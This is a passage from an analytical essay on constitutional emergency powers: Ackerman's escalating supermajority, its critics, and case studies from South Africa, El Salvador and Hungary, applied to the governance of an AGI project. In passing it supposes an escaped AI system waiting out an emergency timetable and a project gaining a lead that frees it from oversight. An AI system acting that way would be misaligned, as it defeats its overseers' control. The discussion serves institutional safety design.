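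These rules have some precedents. In 2003 the German chancellor's party chaired only nine of the 21 committees in the Bundestag. Ackerman found only one constitution, Ethiopia's, that dealt with information in an emergency. It creates an inquiry board that must publish the names of arrested people within a month and advise the legislature on any request for an extension. He cites it with some embarrassment because he doubts Ethiopia's claim to be a democracy, and the clause itself is no evidence that the board did its job.

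It can be hard to say which party is the "opposition" in a country like the United States, where one party may hold the presidency and another Congress. Ackerman would give the oversight seats to whichever party does not hold the presidency, even if it has a majority in Congress, because the president controls the secrets. That test would also work for an AGI project, which has no opposition party. The people who check the evidence should neither produce it nor report to anyone who does. Directors nominated by a government or outside investors might qualify, but the head of the project's own safety team would not.

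Ackerman also wants the state to compensate innocent detainees out of the security services' own budget, so that an agency loses money when it holds the wrong people. He concedes that agencies may expect the legislature to reimburse them, but thinks the risk that it won't would still influence them a little.

### Poland's fixed end

Poland's constitution is stricter. The president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days, and the Sejm, the stronger house of parliament, can extend it once by up to 60 days, so it must end within 150 days whatever the circumstances. Ackerman traces the rule to Poland's long emergency in the 1980s and understands the motive, but he thinks hard limits like this invite officials to break the law. An escalating supermajority would let an overwhelming majority of legislators lawfully extend the emergency. It would also leave the elected leader in charge, unlike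 a Roman dictatorship.

Ackerman's preference for the escalating supermajority over Poland's rule depends on nobody controlling the body that votes on renewals. If eight of a board's nine directors are loyal to the holder of emergency authority, the escalating supermajority never ends that authority, whereas with a fixed end date the holder would have to break a rule openly on a known day to keep it. If the directors are independent, Ackerman's rule is better, because they can extend the authority when a crisis runs long. An AGI project's founders would have to guess whether their board will be independent when the emergency comes.

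### A scheme for panics, and an AGI emergency

Ackerman's design assumes that the state will survive. He argues that even terrorists who destroyed Washington or New York would not replace the government, so he justifies emergency powers by the need to reassure the public, not by a threat to the state's existence. He thinks constitutions should distinguish emergencies that threaten the state's existence from those that don't, and praises Canada, where parliament must renew a terrorism emergency every 30 days but a war emergency only every 120. He leaves open whether an escalating supermajority would suit a war.

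Ackerman's rule also assumes that attacks are occasional. He doubts that any legal design could hold back repression in a society under constant attack, such as one facing a Palestinian intifada that continued for years at the intensity it had when he wrote. An AGI race would strain both assumptions, since the project's leaders would call the race existential and the pressure would not let up between crises.

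The argument that the emergency should be on a path to extinction is the weakest when applied to an AGI project. Ackerman assumes that the danger fades as the threshold rises, but in a race the danger might grow. Suppose a project is six months ahead of a hostile rival when its leaders declare an emergency, and only one month ahead when they need 80 per cent to renew it. Just over a fifth of the voters could then end the emergency when the danger is greatest. In Ackerman's setting, ending an emergency too early may lead to another terrible attack, but the state would survive, whereas in an AGI race it might not.

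A changed version of his point about growing harm partly makes up for this. In an AGI emergency, the holder's ability to ignore the renewing body would grow with time, so ending the emergency authority too late could be as permanent a mistake as ending it too early. It is hard to say which would be worse, but ending too late seems more likely, because the people who want to continue hold most of the evidence and can present it as they please. That is a reason to keep a rising threshold even for a danger to the state's survival, though a weaker one than Ackerman had.

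Rising vote requirements could even make the holder of emergency powers less restrained. The expected restraint depends on the holder wanting votes in the sixth month. A director who expects to have a decisive strategic advantage by then has no reason to please the voters and a strong reason to use his powers as hard as possible in the first two months, when a simple majority is enough. Ackerman could ignore this possibility because a few months of detaining suspects does not make a president independent of Congress. For an AGI project, the higher thresholds can encourage restraint only if they take effect well before the project could do without the voters' approval.

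Repeated debate is still useful if the people debating are informed. Cover for dissenters is still useful after an incident with a visible course, such as the theft of a model, because a director who votes against renewal can say that the worst is over. In a race, that moment never comes. The clear vote threshold remains the most useful. As long as the result is public, an engineer, judge or supplier who doesn't know how close a rival is can still tell from the vote count whether an order is lawful.

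Other constitutions require a supermajority at the start. Germany needs two thirds of the Bundestag, and the consent of the second chamber, to declare a "state of defence" when an armed attack is imminent, and Hungary also required two thirds at the time Ackerman wrote. This suits a claim of existential danger quite well, because two thirds should agree if the danger is obvious. But Ackerman points out a weakness in Germany's rule. The state of defence lasts until a majority of both chambers votes to end it, so the government needs no further vote to continue it.

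### Tribe and Gudridge: is reassurance the right aim?

The *Yale Law Journal* soon published two responses. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) doubt that reassurance should be the main aim of any emergency regime. They argue that the public may be right to be afraid, and that its fear pushes the government to fix real problems. The work that prevents attacks is often dull, such as sharing and sorting information better, and dramatic arrests might reduce the pressure to do that work by making people feel safe. They conclude that Ackerman offers broad, short-lived powers when the country needs narrow, permanent ones.

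Ackerman's answer, as Tribe and Gudridge report it, is that the case to fear most is a "double whammy", a second murderous strike soon after the first, because it would destroy confidence in the government. They reply that the attacks in the three years after 2001 had mostly not followed that pattern. Their objection seems right about an AGI race. A project that knows it will always have rivals should write permanent rules for fast safety testing rather than rely on suspending its slow ones. The objection is weaker after an accident or theft, because a thief may copy the model or use it within days, and the first response could matter most.

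Tribe and Gudridge also attack Ackerman's insistence that only an actual attack can justify a declaration. Ackerman had argued that security services always report serious threats and always do so in secret, so a leader could find a "clear and present danger" whenever he wanted one. Tribe and Gudridge reply that special powers that help to prevent attacks would be more useful on September 10 than on September 12. Both arguments are right. A project director's claim that a rival is about to overtake him is the sort Ackerman distrusts, but some AI accidents may be preventable only if emergency powers are available before any damage occurs. Powers that require actual damage will sometimes come too late, but if the project allows them earlier, the safeguard against misuse will depend on who checks the director's evidence.

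### Would rising thresholds make voters more extreme?

Tribe and Gudridge, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, warn that group members may hide their doubts when everyone else seems sure, and that people who broadly agree tend to talk each other into a more extreme version of their view. Repeated deliberation may make these problems worse, and so may a supermajority requirement. The search for 80 per cent support could draw undecided members into the majority when it was supposed to give them a reason to leave it.

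By their account, Ackerman replied that such findings come from research that applies better to juries and similar groups than to legislatures. They accept that nobody can know in advance how legislators would behave, and that sharing information across parties might help. Ackerman's reply is reasonable for a parliament, whose members have parties and voters of their own. It is much less reassuring for an AGI project, because nine directors who meet in private, know one another and hear the same briefings are a lot like a jury.

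### A timetable that everyone can read

Tribe and Gudridge think the expiry date itself does damage, because people who believe harsh measures will end in two months may object to them less, and the measures spread anyway. Tribe and Gudridge mention a 2003 Illinois case in which a judge allowed a public law library to turn away a man without photo identification, partly because of September 11. No emergency statute would have covered that. They also expect each new attack to look like proof that the last emergency regime failed, so legislators would rewrite it with fewer protections each time.

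An attacker can also use a public schedule to decide how long to wait. The falling threshold makes this a little worse, because just after expiry the legislature needs 80 per cent to respond to an attack. Terrorists would probably gain little from this, since outrage at the attack would produce the votes. The problem is harder for an AGI project. A rival could plan around the date on which the project must return to slower testing, and an escaped AI system that had read the project's charter could stay quiet until the emergency lapsed. But keeping the schedule secret would be worse, because outsiders could no longer tell when the holder had kept its emergency authority past the deadline.

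### Ackerman's reply: the alternative is war

Tribe and Gudridge would rather rely on courts and ordinary constitutional law. In *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman (2004) answers that this leaves a president with two words for a terrorist attack, "crime" and "war", and that he will choose "war". Once the public believes in a war on terrorism, a president can present the invasion of another country as just a battle in that war and avoid asking Congress. Ackerman argues that courts won't stop him, since the Supreme Court refused throughout the Vietnam War to hear any case that challenged the war's constitutionality. A state of emergency would give presidents a milder word and put limits on their power.

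This argument applies well to an AGI project. A project with no emergency procedure will still face crises, and its leaders will look for other language that lets them set the rules aside, such as "We are at war with our competitors." The argument's weakness is that a leader could declare an emergency to gain its powers and also talk of war to win support. Ackerman thinks his critics are right to be sceptical, and he says that no design can guarantee against a demagogue who exploits mass fear to destroy all sense of constitutional restraint.

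### Cole: the people who pay have no vote

In the other response, *The Priority of Morality*, the law professor David Cole objects that the state should not lock up people it has no reason to suspect, even if a large majority votes for it. Ackerman had already admitted that mass detention would violate the rights of countless innocent people. He would reduce the injustice with compensation, access to lawyers and an absolute ban on torture, and he considers the remaining harm tragic but necessary to avoid something worse.

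Cole's objection is the harder one for an AGI project to answer. Ackerman can at least say that the detainees live in a country whose legislators answer to voters, and that some of those legislators represent them. The people in a foreign laboratory that a project sabotages have no such representatives. An escalating supermajority limits how long insiders can keep a power, but it doesn't settle whether they should have it. For attacks on outsiders, the best rule may be a flat prohibition that no majority can lift, like Ackerman's ban on torture.

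### Vermeule: who would pass such a law?

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor more sympathetic to executive power, later argued that Ackerman's account of the problem rules out his solution. Ackerman says that frightened legislators give presidents whatever they ask for and that presidents exploit this. If so, it is hard to see why the same people would pass a law that limits the president's power, or respect it when the next attack comes.

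Ackerman has a partial answer. He wants legislators to pass the law in a calm period, when they can see the danger of their own future panic. He also thinks the president would have a reason to agree. Congress repealed the main detention statute more than thirty years before Ackerman wrote, so if the Supreme Court rejected the president's claim to detain people on his own authority, the president would have to ask Congress for that power and accept limits in return. This bargain works only if the president needs something from Congress. But Ackerman acknowledges that in the 1970s presidents and their allies in Congress blocked every attempt to limit presidents' claims to act alone in emergencies, even though there had been no recent attack.

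The same is true of an AGI project. Its leaders might accept limits while they still need investors, electricity, chips and government permission. Once the project has a long lead, they have much less reason to accept limits or keep to them.

Even if legislators pass the law, a later majority can repeal it. Ackerman imagines a vote to extend an emergency that fails despite winning 75 to 25, after which the 75 move to abolish the whole framework, which takes only 51 votes. He thinks many of them would hesitate, because abolishing a safeguard written in calmer times would start a loud public argument about the survival of democracy, and the Supreme Court would treat the broken framework as a warning. A company's board doesn't face this scrutiny. If its charter lets a simple majority of directors amend the renewal rule, five out of nine can remove the 80 per cent threshold in a closed meeting,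 and outsiders may not hear of it until several months into the emergency.

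## South Africa: a rising threshold in the constitution, and a way round it

South Africa's emergency rules are much harder to change than a company's charter. Section 37 of the 1996 constitution, which governs states of emergency, is part of the Bill of Rights, and amending it takes two thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces. Ackerman called section 37 the first supermajoritarian escalator in any constitution, and was encouraged that a constitutional convention had adopted the idea after bitter experience. But no president appears to have declared a state of emergency under section 37. In 2020 the government responded to Covid-19 by taking sweeping powers under an ordinary disaster law, and it kept them for two years without needing a vote in parliament.

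### The emergencies that section 37 answered

Under apartheid, the Public Safety Act of 1953 let the South African government proclaim an emergency for up to twelve months, then issue a new proclamation when the old one ran out. The government used the Act in 1960, after police shot dead 69 people at Sharpeville, and again in parts of the country in July 1985. In June 1986 President P. W. Botha imposed emergency rule nationwide, and the government proclaimed a new emergency each June until 1989. Police detained tens of thousands of people without trial. The time limit did little because the government could renew the emergency on its own.

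Section 37 takes that decision away from the holder. Judge Makgoka sets out the rules in the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa's *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs* (2024). The president may declare a state of emergency only when war, invasion, insurrection, disorder, natural disaster or another public emergency threatens the life of the nation, and only if the declaration is necessary to restore peace and order. The declaration lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months and must follow a public debate in the Assembly. The first extension needs a majority of all 400 members, or 201 votes, and later ones need 60 per cent, or 240 votes.

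Any competent court may rule on whether the declaration, an extension or a particular measure is valid. Emergency laws may override some constitutional rights, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires. A table lists the rights that stay protected, with life and human dignity protected in full and the others only in part. Under a 1997 statute, the Assembly can strike down any emergency regulation, and the president may not use regulations to change how members of parliament are elected or what parliament can do, so the president cannot lawfully remake the body that votes on renewal.

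Ackerman's worry about a dominant party was realistic. The African National Congress (ANC) had won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, 26 more than it needed to renew an emergency for as long as it liked. It stayed above 240 until the 2019 election, so for about twenty years section 37 gave the opposition no power to end an emergency. In 2019 the ANC fell to 230 seats, which left it ten votes short when the pandemic came.

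### Two years of ministerial notices

The government used the Disaster Management Act of 2002. The Legal Resources Centre, a South African public-interest law group, describes the country's disaster laws as among the most progressive in the developing world, at least on paper (*Disaster Management Report*, 2026). The Act lets a cabinet minister declare a national state of disaster if existing law is inadequate or if "other special circumstances" justify it. The minister may then restrict movement, control premises, limit alcohol sales and take "other steps" necessary to contain the disaster. The declaration lapses after three months, but the minister can extend it by a month at a time, as often as she likes, by publishing a notice in the government gazette.

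Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, the minister for cooperative governance, declared the state of disaster on 15 March 2020, and a national lockdown began on 26 March. The government then moved the country between five alert levels, the strictest of which required people to stay at home and many businesses to close. The United Nations listed South Africa among 15 countries with troubling allegations of police abuse during the pandemic.

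The first three months ran out in mid-June 2020, and 22 monthly extensions then kept the state of disaster going until President Cyril Ramaphosa ended it in April 2022. If the government had used a state of emergency over the same period, it would have needed eight votes, one by simple majority in April 2020 and seven at 60 per cent between July 2020 and January 2022.

| | State of emergency | State of disaster |
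|---|---|---|
| Who declares it | President | Minister |
| First period | Up to 21 days | 3 months |
| Each extension | Up to 3 months | 1 month |
| Who extends it | National Assembly, by majority and then by 60% | Minister |
| Assembly votes needed, March 2020 to April 2022 | 8 | 0 |

Parliament kept working. Its committees questioned ministers, and both houses changed their rules to allow online meetings. But the Act did not require any of this, and a committee could not have overturned a regulation even by a unanimous vote.

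### What the courts decided

Freedom Front Plus, a small opposition party, argued in 2020 that the Act allowed what was effectively a state of emergency without section 37's safeguards. The High Court concluded that a state of disaster did not need the same controls, because rights remain in force and anyone can ask a court whether a restriction is justified, whereas in a state of emergency the government can set rights aside.

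The Democratic Alliance, the largest opposition party, brought a similar case during the lockdown. The Constitutional Court declined to hear it directly at that stage. A special three-judge bench of the High Court rejected it by two to one, and in April 2024 the Supreme Court of Appeal dismissed the party's appeal by four to one. The party accepted that the two regimes were legally different, but complained that a minister could get much the same result under the Act without asking parliament.

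Writing for the majority, the court's president, Mahube Molemela, answered that the minister could extend a state of disaster only when objective facts, not just her own belief, showed that the extension was necessary. Parliament also kept its ordinary powers to question ministers, summon them and remove the government by a vote of no confidence.

Makgoka dissented. He pointed out that detention without trial was the only significant emergency power the minister lacked. Parliament's oversight had depended on its goodwill, and a more obedient parliament could let the minister renew the state of disaster without good reason. He would have required parliament to approve a declaration beforehand where possible, or to ratify it soon afterwards if the disaster was sudden, and to approve every extension.

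The majority was probably right that the Act did not let the minister suspend rights. Makgoka seems right about the practical effect, and the timing of the court cases supports him. Courts did review individual rules, and they upheld limits on movement and trade but found a ban on tobacco sales unjustified. The appeal court ruled on tobacco in 2022, almost two years after ministers had lifted the ban. Judges who must decide whether an extension is "necessary" also lack the simple vote count that Ackerman wanted them to rely on.

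The Democratic Alliance proposed a much weaker remedy than section 37. It would have let the Assembly cancel a declaration, an extension or a regulation by resolution, but each would have stayed in force unless members acted. The ANC, with 230 seats, could have defeated any such resolution on a party-line vote. The Parliament of the Republic of South Africa's *Disaster Management Amendment Bill* (2021) went further, limiting a declaration to 21 days unless the Assembly extended it. According to its long title, in Polity's *Disaster Management Amendment Bill* (2021), it also set the majorities needed for extensions. The bill had not become law by April 2024, since the Act as the appeal court then quoted it still let the minister extend a state of disaster by herself.

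### Did ministers avoid section 37 because of the vote?

A state of emergency must be necessary to restore peace and order. In March 2020 South Africa faced a virus, not a breakdown of order, so a court might well have struck down a declaration. The Disaster Management Act of 2002 defines a disaster to include events that threaten to cause disease, so it was the obvious tool at first.

The government would also probably have won the early votes. The ANC had enough seats for the first extension. In July 2020 it would have needed ten more votes, and the Economic Freedom Fighters, a left-wing party with 44 seats, opposed easing the lockdown.

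The riots of July 2021, in which more than 300 people died, fitted section 37 better. Ramaphosa sent in the army but didn't declare a state of emergency. The 60 per cent threshold hardly explains this, since he could have declared one for 21 days without a vote and extended it for three months with his own party's votes. He may have thought that soldiers were enough. Memories of the 1980s may also have made any South African president reluctant to use the word "emergency".

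The threshold could have mattered more later in the pandemic, when people were tired of restrictions and the opposition had less reason to help. Even if no minister considered the vote count, the Act spared the government from having to persuade ten opposition members every three months. Ministers chose the Act for good reasons in March 2020, but it could also protect them from a vote they might have lost in 2021.

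### How other governments chose

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, studied why governments declared emergencies over Covid-19. About half the world's governments, 99 in all, had declared one by 10 May 2020. The study scores each constitution on how hard it is to declare an emergency and on how much power the executive gains by doing so, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. It then tracks as many as 158 countries day by day until they declared an emergency.

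Governments that stood to gain more power were much more likely to declare an emergency, while the difficulty of declaring one made no clear difference. This is some evidence against the idea that hurdles lead governments to use other routes. But the difficulty score is based on who must declare and approve an emergency and how many grounds the constitution allows. It does not measure how hard renewal is, where section 37 is strictest. Bjørnskov and Voigt also conclude that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. That seems too strong, because in their own estimates governments with more recorded infections were more likely to declare an emergency.

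The study's evidence on substitution comes from decree powers, which let a president or prime minister make law without the legislature. The table gives the share of governments that declared an emergency.

| | Weak decree powers | Strong decree powers |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies, small gain from an emergency | 79% | 41% |
| Democracies, large gain | 79% | 60% |
| Autocracies, small gain | 18% | 45% |
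| Autocracies, large gain | 57% | 20% |

Democratic governments that could already rule by decree declared emergencies less often, which is consistent with decrees substituting for emergency declarations. The pattern for autocracies is mixed. The figures are also simple shares, unadjusted for other differences between countries, so they are suggestive at most.

Two of the study's examples resemble South Africa. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency. India's government imposed a strict national lockdown by executive order without involving parliament. Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest that both governments avoided declaring a state of emergency because earlier ones had made such declarations very unpopular.

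Bjørnskov and Voigt's data do not cover South Africa's way round its constitutional threshold, because the decree score measures only powers in the constitution, and the Disaster Management Act is an ordinary statute. In *State of Emergency* (2024), they explain that they exclude statutes because governments can change them quickly, so statutes do not really bind anyone. This is sensible for a study of constitutions, but it leaves out laws that a government might use to get round a constitution's limits.

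Earlier work by Bjørnskov and Voigt gives more support to the idea that constitutional hurdles matter. *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (2018) found that countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies more often than countries with them. Where provisions existed, governments declared emergencies more often when the constitution made it easier to declare one. The pandemic may have been an exception because few legislatures would have refused an emergency declaration in March 2020, however strict the rule.

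An approval requirement may also lead governments to break the law. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, about one in seven. Declarations that needed the approval of a second chamber of parliament were more likely to be unlawful. This may only be because a longer procedure has more steps to get wrong, but some leaders may also skip a vote they expect to lose.

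Removing the hurdles would be a poor answer. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found in *Emergencies* that, after natural disasters, basic human rights suffered more in countries where it was easier to declare an emergency.

### The other routes inside an AGI project

An AGI project could easily repeat South Africa's mistake. Suppose its charter requires 80 per cent of the board to keep suspending safety tests, while a separate policy lets the chief executive grant "temporary exemptions" for a month at a time. When a rival releases a strong model, even a chief executive acting in good faith could prefer an exemption, because it is quicker and avoids the word "emergency". After a year of exemptions, the tests would have been suspended just as if the board had voted for it, but no director would have had a chance to vote no.

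Makgoka's approach avoids this because he compared what the minister could do under each law and paid little attention to what the law called the situation. An AGI project's renewal vote should depend on what the project does, such as using a model for more than thirty days without the required tests, whichever policy permits it.

A project needs some quick exemptions, just as a country must be able to respond to a flood without a constitutional debate. The South African courts had a point when they said that lesser powers need lighter control, but the 2002 Act's catch-all clause and unlimited extensions let a lesser power grow into something close to emergency rule. A project could keep a light procedure for small exemptions if it listed exactly what they could cover and capped their total length, counting consecutive exemptions as one.

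## El Salvador: a supermajority vote every month since 2022

El Salvador's government declared a state of emergency, the *régimen de excepción*, in March 2022 to fight criminal gangs. It needs a supermajority of the Legislative Assembly to renew the emergency about every thirty days, and by 24 November 2026 it had won all 57 renewal votes. South Africa's ministers, by contrast, extended their Covid powers for two years without a vote in parliament.

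### What the constitution requires

Article 29 of El Salvador's 1983 constitution, in its current text (Asamblea Constituyente, *Constitución de la República de El Salvador*, 2024), permits the suspension of some rights during a war, a rebellion, an epidemic or a grave disturbance of public order, among other grounds. The legislature, or in some cases the executive, can suspend freedom of movement, expression and association, and the privacy of correspondence. But the state can suspend the right to a defence or the 72-hour limit on police detention only if three quarters of all elected deputies agree, and even then the police may hold someone for no more than 15 days.

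Article 131 also requires a public roll-call vote to suspend rights, with at least two thirds of elected deputies in favour. An ordinary law needs only half plus one. These thresholds are based on all elected deputies, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

Under article 30, a suspension lasts at most 30 days. The Assembly may prolong it "for an equal period" by a new decree if the circumstances that caused it continue. Without a new decree, the suspended rights return automatically. Article 131 also requires a two-thirds vote to restore rights, so the automatic return lets opponents who lack two thirds end the emergency by withholding enough votes to block the next renewal.

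The constitution does not specify the majority for an extension, but each one suspends the right to a defence again, so the natural reading is that each needs three quarters. It also doesn't clearly state how many extensions are allowed. According to Infobae's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba nueva prórroga del Régimen de Excepción en El Salvador* (2026), the Sala de lo Constitucional, the Supreme Court chamber that hears constitutional cases, held in a case about the 2020 pandemic that article 30 does not forbid successive extensions, as long as each is reasonable and lasts no more than 30 days. The ruling rejected the reading that "an equal period" means a single extension, which would have ended every emergency within 60 days, an even stricter limit than Poland's. The government cites this ruling when it asks for another month.

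### Fifty-seven renewals

On Saturday 26 March 2022, gangs killed 62 people, the highest daily toll in decades. President Nayib Bukele asked for emergency powers that night, and the Assembly approved them within hours. Notife's *Estado de sitio en El Salvador por asesinatos atribuidos a pandillas*, citing the news agency AFP, reports that 67 of the 84 deputies voted in favour and none against, with 4 abstaining and 13 absent.

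Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, had won 56 seats in the 2021 election, two thirds of the chamber. Suspending suspects' rights required three quarters, so the party needed seven votes from outside. It already had allies in small parties and a few independents, who went on to vote for the extensions month after month.

The first decree also suspended freedom of association. The Assembly later dropped that suspension but kept those of the right to a defence, the 72-hour limit, and the privacy of correspondence and telecommunications. Two of these need the largest majority, so the higher threshold does not seem to have discouraged the government from using them.

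The Assembly that took office in May 2024 has 60 seats, down from 84, and the government's bloc holds 57 of them. Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026) reports that the 57th extension passed on 24 November with 57 votes. Claudia Ortiz, of the small party VAMOS, cast the only vote against, and the two deputies of the conservative party ARENA were absent. The emergency now runs until at least 26 December 2026. Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026) reports that the government, in the decree, put the number of people detained since 2022 at 93,694.

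### How renewal became routine

Every thirty days the cabinet sends a renewal request, and the Assembly waives the committee stage and votes, often on the same day. The short term has therefore not produced the monthly debate it should have. El Salvador is a strong case for Gersen's worry about strings of short renewals, because each vote decides only the next month and nobody in the governing bloc has to defend an emergency of nearly five years.

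The government's reasons have also changed. In March 2022, the Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Decreto N° 333* (2022) justified the emergency by a rise in killings over "the last hours". The preamble to the May 2026 extension, printed with the decree, cites more than 1,218 days without a homicide under Bukele as proof that the emergency must continue. Article 30 allows an extension only if the original circumstances persist, and article 31 requires the state to restore rights when they disappear. Those articles have no effect if the emergency can be justified by both a wave of killings and its end.

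It is also unclear when the task will be complete. La Nación's *El Salvador, aprobada la 47 prórroga del régimen excepcional* reports that the majority promised, when it passed the 47th extension, that the emergency would last until "the last gang member" is in prison. In April 2022 the government estimated that the country had about 80,000 gang members. It has since detained more people than that, but by August 2023 a police database had put the number of gang members at 120,000. The Romans could see when Lucius Manlius had hammered in his nail, but in El Salvador the police who use the emergency powers also estimate how much work remains.

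Under article 131, the Assembly also elects the Supreme Court's judges, the attorney general and the official who defends human rights. A bloc that can win every renewal vote therefore has a large say in who reviews its decisions.

An AGI project could fall into the same routine. Suppose its board has suspended outside safety tests for a month, and before each vote to renew the suspension, the chief executive reports that nothing has gone wrong. Directors could take this as a reason to continue, though it is better evidence that the project can safely restore the tests. To avoid this, the board should have to find each time that the ordinary rules could not handle the current danger.

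### The government's case and its critics'

The government has a good case on crime. The homicide rate fell from about 103 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 18 in 2021. A governing-party deputy quoted in Infobae's *El Salvador extiende el régimen de excepción por 30 días más* (2026) put it at 1.3 in June 2026. Officials counted 1,147 homicides in 2021 and 496 in 2022, when the emergency was in force for most of the year. By November 2026 the government had counted 1,263 days without a homicide since the emergency began, about three days in four.

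Most of the fall in homicides since 2015 came before the emergency, so emergency powers cannot explain all of it. In 2021 the United States accused Bukele's government of buying peace from the gangs in a secret deal, which he denied. The figures also come from the government, and a homicide count would miss victims who have not been found. Cesia Rivas, a VAMOS deputy, has asked in the Assembly about disappeared people and clandestine graves. Even with these doubts, the decline since 2022 is probably too large to dismiss.

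The emergency is also popular. Infobae's *El Salvador suma una nueva extensión de régimen de excepción* (2026) reports that a governing-party deputy cited a CID Gallup poll in which 95 per cent backed the government's security policy. A Central American University poll is more useful because it asked about the extensions themselves. It found that 68.9 per cent wanted them to continue, while 28 or 29 per cent thought it was time for permanent alternatives, such as better criminal investigation.

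Critics point to people arrested by mistake, and some of the evidence comes from the government. The security minister, Gustavo Villatoro, confirmed in January 2023 that the authorities had released 3,313 people because they could not link them to gangs, according to El Salvador Now (2023). By that November the figure was over 7,000 of some 73,800 detained, and civil society groups had recorded more than 5,000 "direct victims" of abuses, as Diario de Los Andes' *El Congreso salvadoreño extiende por vigésima vez el régimen de excepción* (2023) reports. About 500 people had reportedly died in prison by March 2026. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, the regional monitoring body, has cited complaints of arbitrary detention and called for an end to the continued use of emergency powers.

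The government's November 2026 figures include more than 12,500 convictions, about 13 per cent of the people detained. Four and a half years into the emergency, tens of thousands of people, some of them surely gang members, still have no verdict, though the power was meant to give the police only a few extra days. Ackerman's rising threshold was meant to limit this harm.

### Would an 80 per cent rule have ended it?

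Under Ackerman's timetable, the bloc's 67 votes would have met the early thresholds. In a chamber of 84, a simple majority is 43 votes, 60 per cent is 51 and 70 per cent is 59. The 80 per cent stage would have begun in late September 2022, six months after the first vote, and required 68 votes (80 per cent of 84 is 67.2), one more than the bloc had. The table applies that threshold to votes near or after that date.

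| Extension | Votes for | Share of all members | Votes needed at 80% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6th, September 2022 | 64 of 84 | 76.2% | 68 | 4 short |
| 8th, November 2022 | 67 of 84 | 79.8% | 68 | 1 short |
| 10th, January 2023 | 67 of 84 | 79.8% | 68 | 1 short |
| 20th, November 2023 | 67 of 84 | 79.8% | 68 | 1 short |
| 52nd, June 2026 | 56 of 60 | 93.3% | 48 | 8 to spare |
| 57th, November 2026 | 57 of 60 | 95.0% | 48 | 9 to spare |

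On these votes, the emergency would have lapsed in autumn 2022, about half a year after it began. But in most months the extension would have failed by a single vote, so the result depends on how the rule counts. In January 2023, 67 deputies voted for the extension, 6 voted against and 10 abstained. The bloc would have won if the rule counted only the 83 who took part, because 67 is 80.7 per cent of them, or if it rounded the required 67.2 votes down. An AGI project's charter should therefore give the number of votes needed, or at least state that absent members count and that fractions round up.

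Under an 80 per cent rule, the government would probably have found the one extra vote it needed. Under the actual rule, the opposition could abstain or stay away with little political risk, because its votes made no difference. With the higher threshold, the whole country would have known which 17 deputies were ending a popular campaign against the gangs. Ackerman expected repeated votes to give dissenters political cover, but Salvadoran dissenters get little of it, because the vote is a public roll call and governing-party deputies accuse the opposition of pacts with the gangs.

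The bloc might also have replaced some deputies with their substitutes, whom the constitution lets the Assembly call in when a deputy cannot attend. In the 2020 case before the Sala de lo Constitucional, the claimants alleged that the Assembly had used substitutes to replace deputies who refused to suspend rights.

If the vote had failed anyway, Ackerman's falling threshold would have let the bloc declare a new emergency two months later, when 59 votes would have been enough. Expiry would also have had limited effect. The criminologist Misael Rivas, interviewed in Canal 12's *Régimen de excepción* (2026), says that if the emergency ended, detainees would not automatically go free and would remain subject to court proceedings. The Assembly had also raised prison terms for gang leaders in 2022, from 6 to 9 years to 40 to 45 years, and because it did so in ordinary law, the longer terms would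 have outlasted the emergency.

Since May 2024, an 80 per cent rule could not have stopped a renewal, because blocking one in the smaller chamber takes 13 deputies and the opposition has three. The bloc of 57 would meet even a 95 per cent threshold. The bloc's size is partly due to Bukele's popularity and may be partly due to the smaller chamber, which tends to leave fewer seats for small parties. A board could have the same problem. If seven of nine directors are loyal to the chief executive, they are one vote short of the eight that an 80 per cent rule requires, but if they abolish one opponent's seat, seven of eight is enough. So a renewal rule also has to protect the size of the body that votes.

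The Assembly's near-unanimous votes also overstate public support. If the chamber had mirrored the Central American University's poll, about 41 of 60 deputies would have voted to continue, enough at 60 per cent but one short of the 42 needed at 70 per cent. Ackerman's rule would then have ended the emergency at its third vote, against the wishes of more than two thirds of the public. Bukele's supporters could fairly call that undemocratic, especially if they believe the emergency saves lives. The best answer is that a lasting majority can pass permanent laws, which have to leave the constitution's protections for suspects in place. That answer is weaker where the same majority can amend the constitution, as this Assembly did in July 2025 when it abolished presidential term limits. It also brought the next presidential election forward to February 2027, on the same day as the legislative election,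 when voters will have a chance to replace the deputies who renew the emergency.

### Hungary: ended by an election

Viktor Orbán's government ruled Hungary by decree for six years, apart from one short break, under a "state of danger". It declared the state of danger for Covid-19 in 2020, then gave the war in Ukraine as a new ground in May 2022 and kept extending it. Topky.sk's *Stav núdze sa v Maďarsku skončil, časť opatrení zakotvili do legislatívy* (2026) counts more than 170 decrees, some almost impossible to connect with the war. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the April 2026 election, and the state of danger ended on 14 May (Erkul Dayanc, *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war*, 2026). Tisza had criticised the decrees, but Magyar asked the outgoing government to prolong the emergency until 31 May to give him time to change the law. Parliament instead wrote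 some of the measures, including caps on fuel prices, into a permanent statute. In September, Magyar's government extended a separate "state of crisis caused by mass migration", in place since 2016, to the end of the year, although Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) finds that the conditions for it no longer exist. A new leader can find inherited powers useful, so an AGI project might do well to have all emergency authority lapse on the day its holder leaves office.

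## The United States: expiry dates and who may renew

El Salvador's emergency continues because its legislature votes for it every month, whereas an American president can extend a national emergency alone. Other American powers expire unless Congress passes a new law, and one kind of tariff must end after 150 days. All three rules came under pressure in 2026, which allows a comparison of how well they worked under the same president.

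### National emergencies: a notice once a year

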